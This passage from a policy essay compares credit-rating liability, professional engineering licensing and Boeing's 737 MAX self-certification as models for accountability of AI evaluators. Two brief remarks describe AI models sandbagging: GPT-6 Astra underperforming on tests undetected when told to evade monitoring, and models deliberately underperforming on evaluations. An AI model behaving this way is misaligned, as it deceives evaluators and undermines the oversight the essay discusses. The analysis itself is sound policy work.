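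Other studies looked at the effects on borrowers. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that low-rated companies cut their borrowing and investment compared with similar unrated ones. Basnet, Blomkvist and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of the Dodd-Frank Acton Acquisition Act*, found that rated companies made fewer acquisitions, but that investors responded better to the ones they made. Some of the abandoned deals may therefore have been bad.

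Langenbucher notes that the easier standard for fraud suits had limited effect in practice. The agencies may therefore have become cautious in response to lawsuits that rarely succeeded. If so, their caution could have faded after 2012, when Dimitrov and colleagues' data end.

Pressure on agencies can improve ratings. Mei Cheng and Monica Neamtiu found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, agencies downgraded companies sooner and rated them more accurately. The Act brought more scrutiny of the agencies but no comparable liability. Critics had faulted the agencies for reacting too slowly to Enron, a complaint they could not answer just by rating every company lower.

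### Two ways to limit strict liability

Partnoy and Coffee both proposed strict liability for gatekeepers before the financial crisis, mainly with auditors in mind. Both argued that it would spare courts the costly task of judging whether a gatekeeper had been careful enough. Partnoy also thought that gatekeepers spent too much on procedures designed to support a legal defence. Both accepted that unlimited strict liability would make gatekeeping unprofitable, but they disagreed about how to limit it.

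*Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (Partnoy, 2004) proposes making the gatekeeper pay a percentage of whatever its client has to pay for securities fraud. The gatekeeper and client would agree on the percentage and publish it, subject to a legal minimum. Investors could then see how strongly the gatekeeper was prepared to back the client. Coffee would also treat the gatekeeper as an insurer, but would cap its liability at a multiple, perhaps ten, of the highest annual revenue it had recently earned from the client.

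Suppose a gatekeeper earns $2 million a year from a client whose fraud causes $1 billion in damages. Coffee's cap, set at ten times that revenue, is $20 million. Under Partnoy's plan, a gatekeeper responsible for 5% of the damages owes $50 million. If the damages are $100 million instead, Coffee's cap is still $20 million, but Partnoy's figure falls to $5 million.

Partnoy objects that a gatekeeper's revenue is unrelated to the size of the harm, so gatekeepers would take too much care over small frauds and too little over large ones. The point about small frauds is weaker, because if Coffee's multiple of revenue is only a cap, a gatekeeper whose client causes $1 million of damage should owe no more than $1 million. Partnoy also points out that a gatekeeper might want to charge a suspicious client more, but under Coffee's plan the higher fee would raise its liability.

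Coffee worried mainly that a percentage share of liability could bankrupt one of the few remaining big audit firms. If a client's market value fell by $50 billion, for example, a 10% share would be $5 billion. Partnoy replied that companies pay far less in damages than they lose in market value. The average shareholder class action settlement was between about $15 million and $24 million in each year from 2000 to 2002, excluding one settlement of $3.5 billion.

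Neither plan would transfer easily to outside evaluators of AI models. If a model caused $10 billion of harm, a 5% share would be $500 million, which would bankrupt a small non-profit. A multiple of revenue would be affordable, but an evaluator that tested a model for free would owe nothing. Langenbucher rejects strict liability for AI gatekeepers for other reasons, discussed with the proposals for AI.

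### When honest clients pay for dishonest ones

Even when a cap limits its liability, a gatekeeper still has to recover its expected losses. Hamdani (2003) warns in *Gatekeeper Liability* that the gatekeeper will raise its fees, and that if it cannot tell honest clients from dishonest ones, the increase may drive out only the honest ones.

Suppose a gatekeeper has 100 clients, and 5 of them will each cause $200 million of harm. Under full strict liability it expects to pay $1 billion, so it must charge each client an extra $10 million to break even. The 95 honest clients leave because each gains only $8 million from the service, while the 5 dishonest clients stay because each expects to make $50 million from fraud. The gatekeeper must then charge those 5 clients $200 million each to recover the same $1 billion, so they leave too.

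A liability cap can keep a market open without preventing any fraud. Capping liability at 10% of the harm would cut the extra fee to $1 million. Both the honest clients and the fraudsters would stay, and the victims would bear $900 million of the loss.

Now suppose the gatekeeper can run a test that costs $1 million per client, catches 4 of the 5 fraudsters and never accuses an honest client. It spends $100 million on testing and expects to pay $200 million for the fraudster it misses. The total is about $3.1 million for each of the 96 remaining clients, so the honest ones stay. Liability also gives the gatekeeper a reason to run the test, since spending $100 million saves it $800 million. Without liability or a reputation to protect, it might have skipped the test and accepted everyone.

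A less accurate test can still be worthwhile. If it also wrongly rejects 19 honest clients, those clients lose $152 million in total, and the extra fee for the others rises to about $3.9 million. Society still avoids $800 million of harm at a cost of $252 million in testing and lost business.

The case for strict liability therefore depends heavily on how well gatekeepers can detect danger. AI evaluators may not be good enough at this yet, given that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on tests without being detected when told to evade monitoring. An evaluator held strictly liable for a model like that would partly be selling insurance, and careful developers would help pay for careless ones.

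### When withdrawal or excess caution is acceptable

One known flaw of gatekeeper liability, according to Tuch, is that gatekeepers may try harder to escape it than to prevent wrongdoing. The rating agencies did this by refusing consent in 2010 and, if Dimitrov and colleagues are right, by giving lower ratings afterwards, though neither response always harms the public.

Withdrawal can be a good result if the service was doing more harm than good. In the invented example, the honest clients gain $760 million in total and the fraudsters cause $1 billion of harm. If no test is available, the public is better off when the gatekeeper closes, provided the fraudsters cannot carry on without it. If the honest clients each gained $12 million, the total would be $1.14 billion and closing would be a mistake.

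For AI, the effect of evaluator liability depends largely on whether a release requires an evaluator's approval. If it does and every evaluator refuses to accept the liability, the model stays unreleased, which may be the right outcome for a model nobody can test adequately. If approval is optional, as it mostly is in 2026, their refusal would just mean less testing before release.

Even mandatory approval works only if the government is willing to let releases stop. Facing a stalled market for car loans and similar debt, the SEC offered relief on the day the law took effect. An AI regulator would probably face similar pressure if evaluators refused to approve an important model, especially if foreign competitors were still releasing theirs. It would help to settle in advance who could test models if private evaluators withdrew, and on what terms.

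Excess caution has a different cause, which Hamdani analysed earlier in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (2002). In the paper's example, a website owner posts photographs worth $200 each, but 10% of them infringe copyright, and each infringement costs $1,000 in damages. The owner can use one of two filters, each costing $20 per photograph. Filter A catches half of the infringing photographs, while Filter B catches 60% but also removes 10% of the legal ones. An owner who hosts the site at home would choose A, because it nets an average of $120 per photograph, compared with $110 for B.

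A hosting company that earns a fixed fee would choose B, even though B leaves society worse off. The company pays for the filter and the damages, which come to $70 per photograph with A and $60 with B, but it does not share in the value of the legal photographs that B removes. A rating agency is in a similar position, because the company it rates, not the agency, pays the higher interest when a rating is too low.

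Excess caution is easier to accept when a wrong approval does much more damage than a wrong refusal. If a safe client gains *G* and a dangerous one causes harm *H*, refusing a client is better for society when the probability of danger is above

*G* / (*G* + *H*)

With a gain of $8 million and a harm of $200 million, the threshold is about 3.8%. If holding back a safe AI model would cost society $100 million and releasing a dangerous one would cause $20 billion of harm, the threshold is about 0.5%. An evaluator could then be right to block a model that is very probably safe. The case for blocking would be weaker if the delay also held up valuable medical research, for example.

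One gatekeeper's caution can also shift risk to another rather than reduce it. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Huang compares competing gatekeepers to residents on opposite banks of a river, where a higher levee on one side sends the flood to the other. A strict evaluator might similarly lose risky developers to a more lenient one, which would raise costs without making any model safer.

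Warnings also lose value when gatekeepers give them too freely, because investors who stop reacting to downgrades may miss the one that matters. Publishing how often evaluators wrongly block or wrongly clear models would put some pressure on them to avoid false alarms. The Dodd-Frank Act requires rating agencies to disclose the accuracy of their past ratings, but a similar rule would be harder to apply to AI because nobody can observe what a blocked model would have done.

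## Licensed engineers and how professions admit and discipline members

An American structural engineer can hold up a whole project by refusing to approve the design, unlike the rating agencies in 2010. Cities generally won't issue a building permit for a large public building until a licensed engineer has approved the structural plans. That engineer is personally responsible for the plans and can lose their licence for careless work. This licensing system is probably the closest existing precedent for personal sign-off on AI models, but most American engineers, including nearly all who write software, work outside it.

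### How an engineer earns a seal

In 1907, Wyoming passed the first American law licensing engineers. *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2018) traces the law to worries about water speculators who called themselves engineers without the training.

Every state now has such a law, with broadly similar requirements. A candidate normally needs a four-year degree from an accredited programme and must pass an exam on the fundamentals of engineering, which many people take around graduation. The candidate then spends four years doing increasingly responsible work under a licensed engineer before taking a professional exam in one specialty.

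The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), the association of state licensing boards, provides both exams. NCEES's *Squared* (2026) reports that in the year to September 2025, 61% of civil engineers taking the fundamentals exam for the first time passed. The first-time pass rate for the professional exam was between 59% and 71%, depending on the branch of civil engineering.

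State boards license engineers and can revoke their licences. Governors appoint most board members. Members of the public hold only 97 of the 623 seats nationwide, and licensed engineers and surveyors hold most of the rest. Engineers therefore largely judge one another, under state authority.

A licensed engineer has a seal, a stamp with the engineer's name and licence number. By putting it on a drawing, the engineer takes responsibility for the work. The drawing then shows who is responsible, even if several teams contributed. As with auditors, though, a client can look for a more compliant engineer.

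### Doctors, lawyers and accountants

Other professions admit members in similar ways, but their members owe their main duty to different people. The table shows the usual American rules, which vary by state.

| Profession | Usual route to a licence | Main duty | Who can take the licence away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering | Degree, two exams, four years of supervised work | Public safety | State engineering board |
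| Medicine | Medical degree, exam in three stages, at least a year of hospital training | The patient | State medical board |
| Law | Law degree, bar exam, character check | The client, within limits set by duties to the courts | Usually the state's highest court |
| Accountancy | Degree, exam in four parts, one or two years of experience | For auditors, the people who rely on the accounts | State accountancy board |

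Engineers, like AI safety staff, protect many people who never hire or meet them. A patient can complain about a bad doctor, but most people who cross a badly designed bridge will never know anything was wrong.

Discipline is rare in the professions that have published figures on it. State medical boards discipline around 3,000 of America's roughly one million licensed doctors a year, or about 0.3%, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards. The American Bar Association reported that about 0.25% of lawyers received public discipline in 2018. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) publishes detailed figures on exams and licences but not on discipline.

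These rates don't show how likely a careless professional is to be punished, because most doctors and lawyers do nothing to deserve punishment in a given year. A low rate could mean good conduct or lax enforcement. Either way, a licensing board that acts mainly on complaints will miss carelessness that nobody notices.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell onto a crowded dance, killing 114 people by most counts. Federal investigators concluded that the most probable cause was weak connections between the walkways' beams and the steel rods supporting them, according to NIST's *Walkway Collapse Kansas City Missouri 1981* (2011).

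In the original design, long rods ran from the roof through the fourth-floor walkway and down to the second-floor one, with separate nuts on the rods supporting each walkway. The steel fabricator wanted to avoid threading the entire length of the rods, so it proposed replacing each with two shorter ones. The second-floor walkway would then hang from the fourth-floor one instead of from the roof.

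If two people are hanging from a rope and the lower one lets go and grabs the upper one's ankles, the rope carries the same weight as before, but the upper person's hands must now support both people. In the same way, the new design made the connections on the fourth-floor walkway carry the weight of two walkways.

Texas A&M University's *The Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (2017) reports that each connection in the original design had to carry 90 kilonewtons, about the weight of nine tonnes. The building code's safety margin required a strength of at least 151 kilonewtons, but tests showed that the original connection would fail at about 91, so the original design already broke the code. The change made the design far more dangerous by doubling the load on each fourth-floor connection to 181 kilonewtons.

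The steel company testified that it had phoned the engineering firm, G.C.E., for approval. G.C.E. denied getting the call. In February 1979 G.C.E. received 42 of the steel company's drawings, including those showing the new rods, and returned them ten days later with the review seal of Jack Gillum, the engineer in overall charge.

The engineer and lawyer Matthew Rechtien writes in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (2014) that neither Gillum nor Daniel Duncan, who ran the project day to day, had reviewed the drawings that showed the change. A technician had checked sizes and materials, but the firm's policy called for a closer review of such connections.

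The engineers had another chance to find the problem in October 1979, when part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction. G.C.E. promised to check all the steel connections and then assured the owner that the whole atrium was safe. The firm later testified that it had asked three times for a representative on site, but that the owner had not wanted to pay for one.

Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint in February 1984. In November 1985 a state commission found Gillum, Duncan and their firm grossly negligent, and all three lost their right to practise engineering in Missouri. A state appeals court upheld the decision in 1988.

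Duncan had recommended the change without checking that it was safe. The case against Gillum rested largely on the fact that he had sealed the plans. He argued that engineers customarily relied on the steel company to design such connections. The court held that Missouri law made the engineer who sealed the plans responsible for the connections "whether he in fact designs them himself or not". It also upheld a finding of unprofessional conduct against Gillum for refusing to accept that responsibility.

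Gillum and Duncan objected that the rods they had designed were not the part that failed. The court replied that causation did not matter in a disciplinary case. A board can therefore punish dangerous work before it hurts anyone, whereas a victim suing for negligence has to show that the carelessness caused the harm. A similar rule for AI would let a board discipline an engineer who approved a model without reading the test results, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

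The court also treated G.C.E.'s failure to follow its own checking policy as evidence of negligence. Rechtien warns that a firm may be worse off with a policy it ignores than with no policy. AI developers could draw the same lesson and promise less in their own safety frameworks.

The seal made it easier to decide who was accountable for the collapse, but it had not ensured that anyone checked the connections. The commission's decision came more than four years after the deaths, and Texas A&M University reports that both men later practised in other states.

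### When a manager overrules the engineer

At the Hyatt, the engineers approved the dangerous design themselves. A professional duty is harder to carry out when an engineer sees the danger but a manager decides to go ahead. In its *Code of Ethics for Engineers*, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a voluntary association, requires engineers whose judgement is overruled in a way that endangers life or property to "notify their employer or client and such other authority as may be appropriate".

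This goes further than the securities lawyers' duty, which only requires reporting as far as the company's directors, because an engineer may also have to tell a building inspector or another regulator. The code generally forbids engineers to reveal a client's information without consent, unless the law or the code authorises or requires it. Engineers also must not seal plans that fall short of engineering standards. If the client insists, they must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project, much like the noisy withdrawal that the SEC proposed for lawyers.

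The phrase "as may be appropriate" leaves engineers to decide whom to tell. In one case, an engineer had warned a town supervisor about a danger. NSPE's ethics board said the engineer should also write to the new owner and, if nobody dealt with the problem within a specific period, go to county or state building officials. A similar rule for AI would need to name the official who receives the report, because unreleased models have no equivalent of the local building inspector.

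An NSPE member who breaks the code might lose their membership, but this alone would not stop them from working. The duty has more force when a state board can enforce a similar rule. An NSPE task force on engineers overruled by managers wrote that all engineers have the duty and that a state licence reinforces it.

A licence doesn't protect an engineer's job, though. In another ethics board case described by NSPE, an engineer rejected a shipment of products and was overruled by a supervisor, who was also a professional engineer. After the engineer took the concern to senior management, the supervisor fired the engineer for insubordination. The engineer then contacted a federal agency. When two people with the same professional duty disagree about whether a product is dangerous, the duty alone does not settle who is right.

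### The industrial exemption

Most American engineers don't have a licence. Hur and colleagues report that 31% of civil engineers had one in 2012, compared with 9% of electrical engineers and 9% of industrial engineers.

A major reason many engineers are unlicensed is the industrial exemption, a provision in many state laws that lets a company's own engineers work on its products without a licence. Employers largely opposed strict licensing in the early 20th century but accepted it on condition that they could use unlicensed people for most tasks. An engineer at a carmaker may therefore design brakes without a licence, while one who designs a school needs a licence or a licensed supervisor.

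ASME's *Industrial Exemption* (2014), a statement from the public affairs arm of the mechanical engineers' society, defends the exemption for companies with proper insurance and safeguards, arguing that they have enough at stake in the safety of their products to protect the public. It also objects that requiring engineers to get separate licences in different states adds work without making anyone safer. The statement says ASME would reconsider its support if most states made it easier to recognise one another's licences.

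NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* takes the opposite view, arguing that someone in the chain of decisions should have a duty to safety that overrides everything else. An employer's insurance may pay for an accident, but it does not give the employee a reason to resist a manager who wants to take the risk.

A gas disaster in Massachusetts gave NSPE a strong example. In September 2018, workers for Columbia Gas were replacing an old cast-iron pipe in the Merrimack Valley. The sensors that controlled the neighbourhood's gas pressure were still connected to it. When the workers disconnected the pipe, the sensors detected falling pressure, and the regulators opened fully to compensate. High-pressure gas rushed into homes, causing explosions and fires that killed one person and damaged 131 buildings.

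The engineer who planned the work had no licence, and Massachusetts did not require one for public utility work. He had not looked at drawings that showed the sensing lines and knew little about what would happen if the lines stopped working. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated, concluded that a full review by every department and a licensed engineer's seal would probably have caught the mistake. NTSB's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018) recommended that Massachusetts end the exemption, and the state did so. In letters to state governors, NTSB (2019) urged the 31 states with exemptions for natural gas projects to remove them.

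The NTSB's conclusion is plausible, but a seal alone might not have prevented the disaster. Gillum's seal did not lead anyone to check the walkway connections, and a licensed engineer without the right drawings might likewise have missed the sensing lines. The department that held maps of the lines had not reviewed the project. A seal would have given an engineer more reason to ask for those maps and the power to hold up the work until they arrived.

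A law that copied the usual engineering exemption would exempt almost all AI safety staff, because they work on their employer's own products. A licence would give them little extra power unless the law also required a licensed person's sign-off, and developers would have the same reason to resist that requirement as earlier employers had.

### The software exam that few people took

Software controls medical devices and aircraft, so some engineers thought its designers should need licences too. In *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada* (2002), Parnas argued that the reasons for licensing other engineers now applied equally to software developers. Texas had begun licensing software engineers in 1998, but the subject had no national exam.

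The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) agreed to develop a professional engineer (P.E.) exam in software engineering after ten state boards wrote in support, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. The National Society of Professional Engineers, the Texas board and two organisations of electrical and computer engineers worked on the exam, which candidates first took in 2013.

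Many computer scientists had opposed licensing software engineers for years. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) worked with the IEEE Computer Society to define the knowledge a software engineer should have, but withdrew from this work in 2000 because it thought the subject was not mature enough for licensing. It feared that a licence would give the public false assurance while excluding some of the best software engineers, whose education differed from that of traditional engineers. Some computer science teachers also worried that universities would have to design their courses around accreditation and would stop experimenting.

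An ACM task force led by John Knight and Nancy Leveson examined whether to license software engineers who work on safety-critical software. In *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002), they considered whether licensing was practical and whether it would protect the public, and argued against using the existing engineering licence. In *Software Engineering's "Body of Knowledge"*, the software-testing specialist Cem Kaner criticised the proposed body of knowledge and urged other critics to put their objections on record, because its supporters were promoting it as a basis for licensing.

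NCEES gave the exam five times, to a total of 81 candidates. In 2018 it announced that it would drop the exam after April 2019. Its policy requires a review when an exam has fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings.

One obstacle was that candidates first had to pass the general fundamentals exam. IEEE-USA InSight noted that many competent software engineers had not studied the right subjects for it, and suggested that those who had studied them could take the computer engineering exam instead.

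But employers' indifference to the licence was probably a bigger obstacle. NCEES still offers the computer engineering exam, but only 21 people took it for the first time in the year to September 2025, compared with 3,677 for the civil engineering exam in transportation. Even with an excellent exam, an AI safety licence could fail in the same way if developers did not need licensed staff.

### Whether licensing improves the work

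Licensing is meant to exclude incompetent people and give those it admits a reason to be careful. It also reduces competition, which can raise prices and leave customers with nobody to help them. Researchers have found good evidence of these harms, while the benefits seem to vary a lot between occupations.

The best evidence that licensing helps comes from childbirth. Anderson, Brown, Charles and Rees (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, studied American laws on midwives between 1900 and 1940. Because states and cities introduced these laws at different times, the researchers could compare changes in maternal deaths where licences became mandatory with changes elsewhere. They found that licensing midwives reduced these deaths by roughly 7%.

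Places that adopted the laws may have improved healthcare in other ways at the same time, though this is less of a problem because they adopted the laws at different times. Midwifery was also well suited to licensing, because many midwives had little formal training and better hygiene could prevent some of the infections that killed many mothers. A licence could therefore require knowledge that clearly saved lives.

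Stricter rules for an already licensed profession may do much less. Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle (2000) compared the dental health of new US Air Force personnel from states with different licensing rules for dentists. People from stricter states did not have better teeth, but dentists in those states charged and earned more. The study can't show whether dentists should need a licence at all, because even the more lenient states required one.

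Kleiner and three colleagues found something similar in 2016 when they studied states that let nurse practitioners work and prescribe medicines more independently of doctors. The price of a routine child health check fell by 3% to 16%, while infant mortality and malpractice insurance premiums did not change noticeably. Those measures could miss smaller effects on health, since a routine check rarely determines whether a child survives.

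Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied an online marketplace for home improvements and found that customers paid more attention to prices and reviews than to whether a worker had a licence. Stricter licensing rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with happier customers. However, customer satisfaction is a poor measure of safety, because a customer may give five stars to an electrician whose wiring will start a fire ten years later. It would be an even worse measure of whether someone had tested an AI model for a rare but catastrophic failure.

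Peter Blair and Bobby Chung (2019) estimated how much licensing restricts entry by comparing areas on either side of state borders where one state licensed an occupation and its neighbour did not. They found that licensing reduced the number of people working in an occupation by an average of 17% to 27%.

Hur and colleagues found that stricter licensing had almost no effect on engineers' pay. They scored each state's licensing requirements and compared the strictest states with the others, using survey data from 2001 to 2012. Engineers in the strictest states earned about 2% more before adjustments. Adjusting for education, experience and other differences reduced the estimate to 0.7%, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the true effect could easily be zero.

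The industrial exemption may explain this, because it lets unlicensed engineers compete for much of the work. The exemption limits how much a licence can raise prices, but it also limits how many dangerous designs a licensed engineer can stop. The study did not measure safety, and it compared states with different rules rather than engineers with and without licences.

Professions can also cite safety to defend their income. NSPE's code once prohibited competitive bidding, and the society told the courts that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. If leading AI companies helped design a licence for AI safety staff, regulators would need to watch for similar rules that mainly kept out competitors.

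For AI safety, having fewer evaluators might be a much bigger problem than paying them more. If licensing reduced their number by 20%, the remaining evaluators would each have to do 25% more useful work to make up for the loss. That might be possible if many of the people excluded were incompetent, but not if the exam mainly excluded talented researchers with unusual backgrounds.

### What AI safety may lack

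A licensing board can judge a structural engineer partly because engineers agree on much of what good work involves. After the Hyatt Regency walkway collapse, the board could compare the connection's strength with what the building code required. An AI safety board would often have no comparable standard. Two competent evaluators might disagree about which tests a model needed, or about whether a good result meant the model was safe or was deliberately underperforming on the test.

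An exam also has to test knowledge that stays useful for years. The laws of mechanics will not change during a civil engineer's career, but an AI evaluator who learned to test the models of 2023 would have had to relearn much of the job by 2026. Four years of supervised experience, as required of bridge engineers, might therefore be a poor guide to an evaluator's competence. The exam could concentrate on statistics, experimental design and security, which change more slowly, but someone who knew all of these could still miss a new kind of dangerous behaviour.

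The profession also needs enough experienced members to write exams and judge complaints. In the year to September 2025, NCEES trained 67 new volunteers to help with its exams, who had been licensed for an average of 9.2 years. Few people have tested advanced AI models for that long. Many people with the right experience work for a few competing companies, so a board might struggle to find a judge who was neither a colleague nor a competitor of the accused.

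The legal scholar Bryan Choi doubts that courts should hold AI engineers to a professional standard of care while the field is new and has little agreement on standards. Chinmayi Sharma, who proposes licensing AI engineers, replies that these are reasons to create a profession, because a profession would push engineers to develop common standards. Wyoming licensed engineers long before most modern building standards existed. But setting standards early could also give a test official approval before anyone knew whether it worked.

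A narrower licence could avoid some of this difficulty if boards punished only dishonesty and obvious neglect, which they could recognise before the field agrees on the best tests. Evaluators could lose their licence for falsifying a result, hiding a failed test or approving a report they had not read. The case against Gillum and Duncan rested partly on similar neglect, since neither had reviewed the drawings that showed the fatal change.

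## Boeing's in-house certifiers and the 737 MAX

The people who certify Boeing's aircraft work for the company they check, as AI safety staff do. But they act on the government's behalf, and Boeing cannot deliver a new airliner without the approvals they help to give. On the 737 MAX, some of them noticed problems that later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. They raised these problems with colleagues but apparently not with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator.

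### How a manufacturer certifies its own aircraft

The FAA issues a type certificate to approve an aircraft's design and an airworthiness certificate for each finished plane. It doesn't have enough engineers to check everything itself, so for more than 50 years it has delegated some of the work to manufacturers' employees. Regulators in other countries do the same.

The current American system dates from 2005. The FAA authorises a company to run a unit of employees who inspect, test and approve on the agency's behalf. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites a government watchdog's warning that this system significantly reduced the FAA's role in approving these employees. During the MAX's development, Boeing paid its certifiers and mostly chose them itself.

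A certifier doing a delegated task is "legally distinct from" the company and must act independently of it, according to the FAA's 2024 *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. The company must give certifiers enough authority and make sure their other duties do not interfere with this work. But the same person may also do ordinary engineering work for Boeing, under a Boeing manager who decides their pay.

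The FAA meant to delegate mainly the review of low-risk or familiar designs and to review novel and safety-critical ones itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 tasks.

That share was not unusual. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. Delegation on this scale was therefore compatible with very safe flying, though pilots and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit.

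### What Boeing changed in MCAS

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When a sensor showed the nose pointing too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots.

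Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, to act only if the aircraft was also under strong g-forces. In March 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds to fix the aircraft's handling near a stall. Boeing dropped the g-force condition and let MCAS move the tail roughly four times as far. A single faulty sensor could now cause MCAS to push the nose down in normal flight, and to do it again after the pilots had corrected it.

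The House committee found that Boeing did not reassess the system or analyse possible failures after this change. AI developers also modify models after testing them, so an evaluator's approval of an earlier version could be just as misleading.

Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved the redesign. He later told the committee's staff he had not known that MCAS depended on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him. His approval gave Boeing a named person responsible for the decision, but he did not understand what he was approving.

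On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Indonesia's accident report also cited a miscalibrated sensor and mistakes by maintenance staff and pilots. American and French investigators argued that Ethiopia's report gave too little weight to the crew's actions. But neither crash would have happened in this way if MCAS had not relied on a single sensor.

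### The warnings that stayed inside Boeing

The House committee identified several occasions when certifiers knew about a problem or helped to decide what the FAA would hear.

| Date | What happened | Where it stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2012 | A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic" | At least four certifiers knew, but the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA |
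| June 2013 | Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, to avoid extra certification and training | A certifier agreed to the plan |
| December 2015 | A certifier asked whether the failure of one sensor could make MCAS misbehave | Boeing kept the single sensor |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a certifier raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation | Colleagues discounted them, and the certifier did not tell the FAA |
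| August 2017 | Boeing found that an alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft | A certifier agreed to delay the repair until 2020 |

The committee acknowledged that not all of this broke FAA rules. Boeing said it had no obligation to give the FAA the documents that recorded the 10-second test, and certifiers often had no obligation to pass on what they knew. Their duty to the FAA was to use independent judgement on their delegated tasks, which is narrower than a duty to report any danger they came across. Because much of the silence was allowed, the MAX is weak evidence about whether a reporting duty gets people to speak up.

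A duty to report would have helped only if the right facts triggered it. In June 2016, when an engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue, a colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety". If the colleague believed that, a duty to report known dangers would not have applied to them. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond to unintended MCAS activation within four seconds. A rule requiring Boeing's certifiers to report any test in which a pilot took longer would have covered the 2012 test, even if they didn't consider the result a safety issue.

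It is less clear whether the FAA would have acted on a report. Its offices did not share information well, and its managers had overruled its own experts on other Boeing designs, including lightning protection on the 787. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS, but the agency let the plane keep flying until after the second crash.

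Raising concerns inside Boeing did not work well either. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the MAX, told the head of the 737 programme in June 2018 that exhausted workers and schedule pressure were endangering safety. He asked Boeing to pause production, and it refused. After retiring, he wrote to the chief executive, then the company's lawyers, and finally every director. None of the directors replied, and the Ethiopian crash happened less than three weeks after his letter to them.

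Pierson took his concerns as far up the company as Part 205 requires a securities lawyer to go, but almost nothing changed. There is no evidence that the production problems he described caused either crash, so pausing production might not have prevented them, though the directors could not have known that when they ignored him.

Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. A committee appointed by the transport secretary judged the FAA's certification system effective. But a 2019 review by aviation authorities from several countries, like the House report, found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's certifiers. It also concluded that the FAA had not fully understood MCAS. The House report's account of Boeing's internal emails and documents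 is probably reliable, though its criticism of delegation is open to dispute.

### The trial of Mark Forkner

The government prosecuted only one person over the MAX, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737. He dealt with the FAA on Boeing's behalf over manuals and pilot training.

In March 2016, hours after executives approved the MCAS redesign, Forkner asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two events.

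Boeing had a strong financial reason to keep training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million on that contract.

In November 2016, Forkner told a colleague in a private message that MCAS was behaving wildly in the simulator and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors said he had just learned that MCAS could activate at low speeds, and that he then hid this from the FAA so that Boeing could avoid more pilot training. In January 2017, he asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of its report on what MAX pilots needed to learn.

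A grand jury indicted Forkner in October 2021. The judge dismissed two charges of fraud involving aircraft parts, which left four charges of wire fraud, each carrying up to 20 years in prison. Forkner's lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes, that he thought the simulator was faulty, and that Boeing and the FAA were using him as a scapegoat. In March 2022, the jury acquitted him after less than two hours of deliberation.

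Forkner's acquittal does not mean that he acted well. Prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he intended to defraud, which is hard when a company divides its knowledge among many people. A licensing board could have asked whether a competent technical pilot would have investigated what he saw and told the FAA. That question is easier to answer, and Forkner might have lost a case that turned on it.

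Even so, punishing Forkner would not have addressed most of the failure. He did not design MCAS, choose to rely on one sensor or negotiate the Southwest contract. When Boeing settled its own criminal case for $2.5 billion in January 2021, the agreement attributed the deception to two technical pilots and said that senior managers had not facilitated it, an account that suited Boeing's executives. Nobody was charged for approving the design, though the SEC later fined the former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, $1 million for misleading investors after the first crash about the MAX's safety. He did not admit wrongdoing.

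Forkner's candid message became a central piece of evidence against him, while people who wrote nothing down were harder to prosecute. The case could also lead AI safety staff to record fewer doubts because they expect prosecutors to read their messages, which would make dangers harder for their colleagues to find. A law could reduce this problem by protecting people who promptly report a mistake, including their own.

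### How much pressure the certifiers felt

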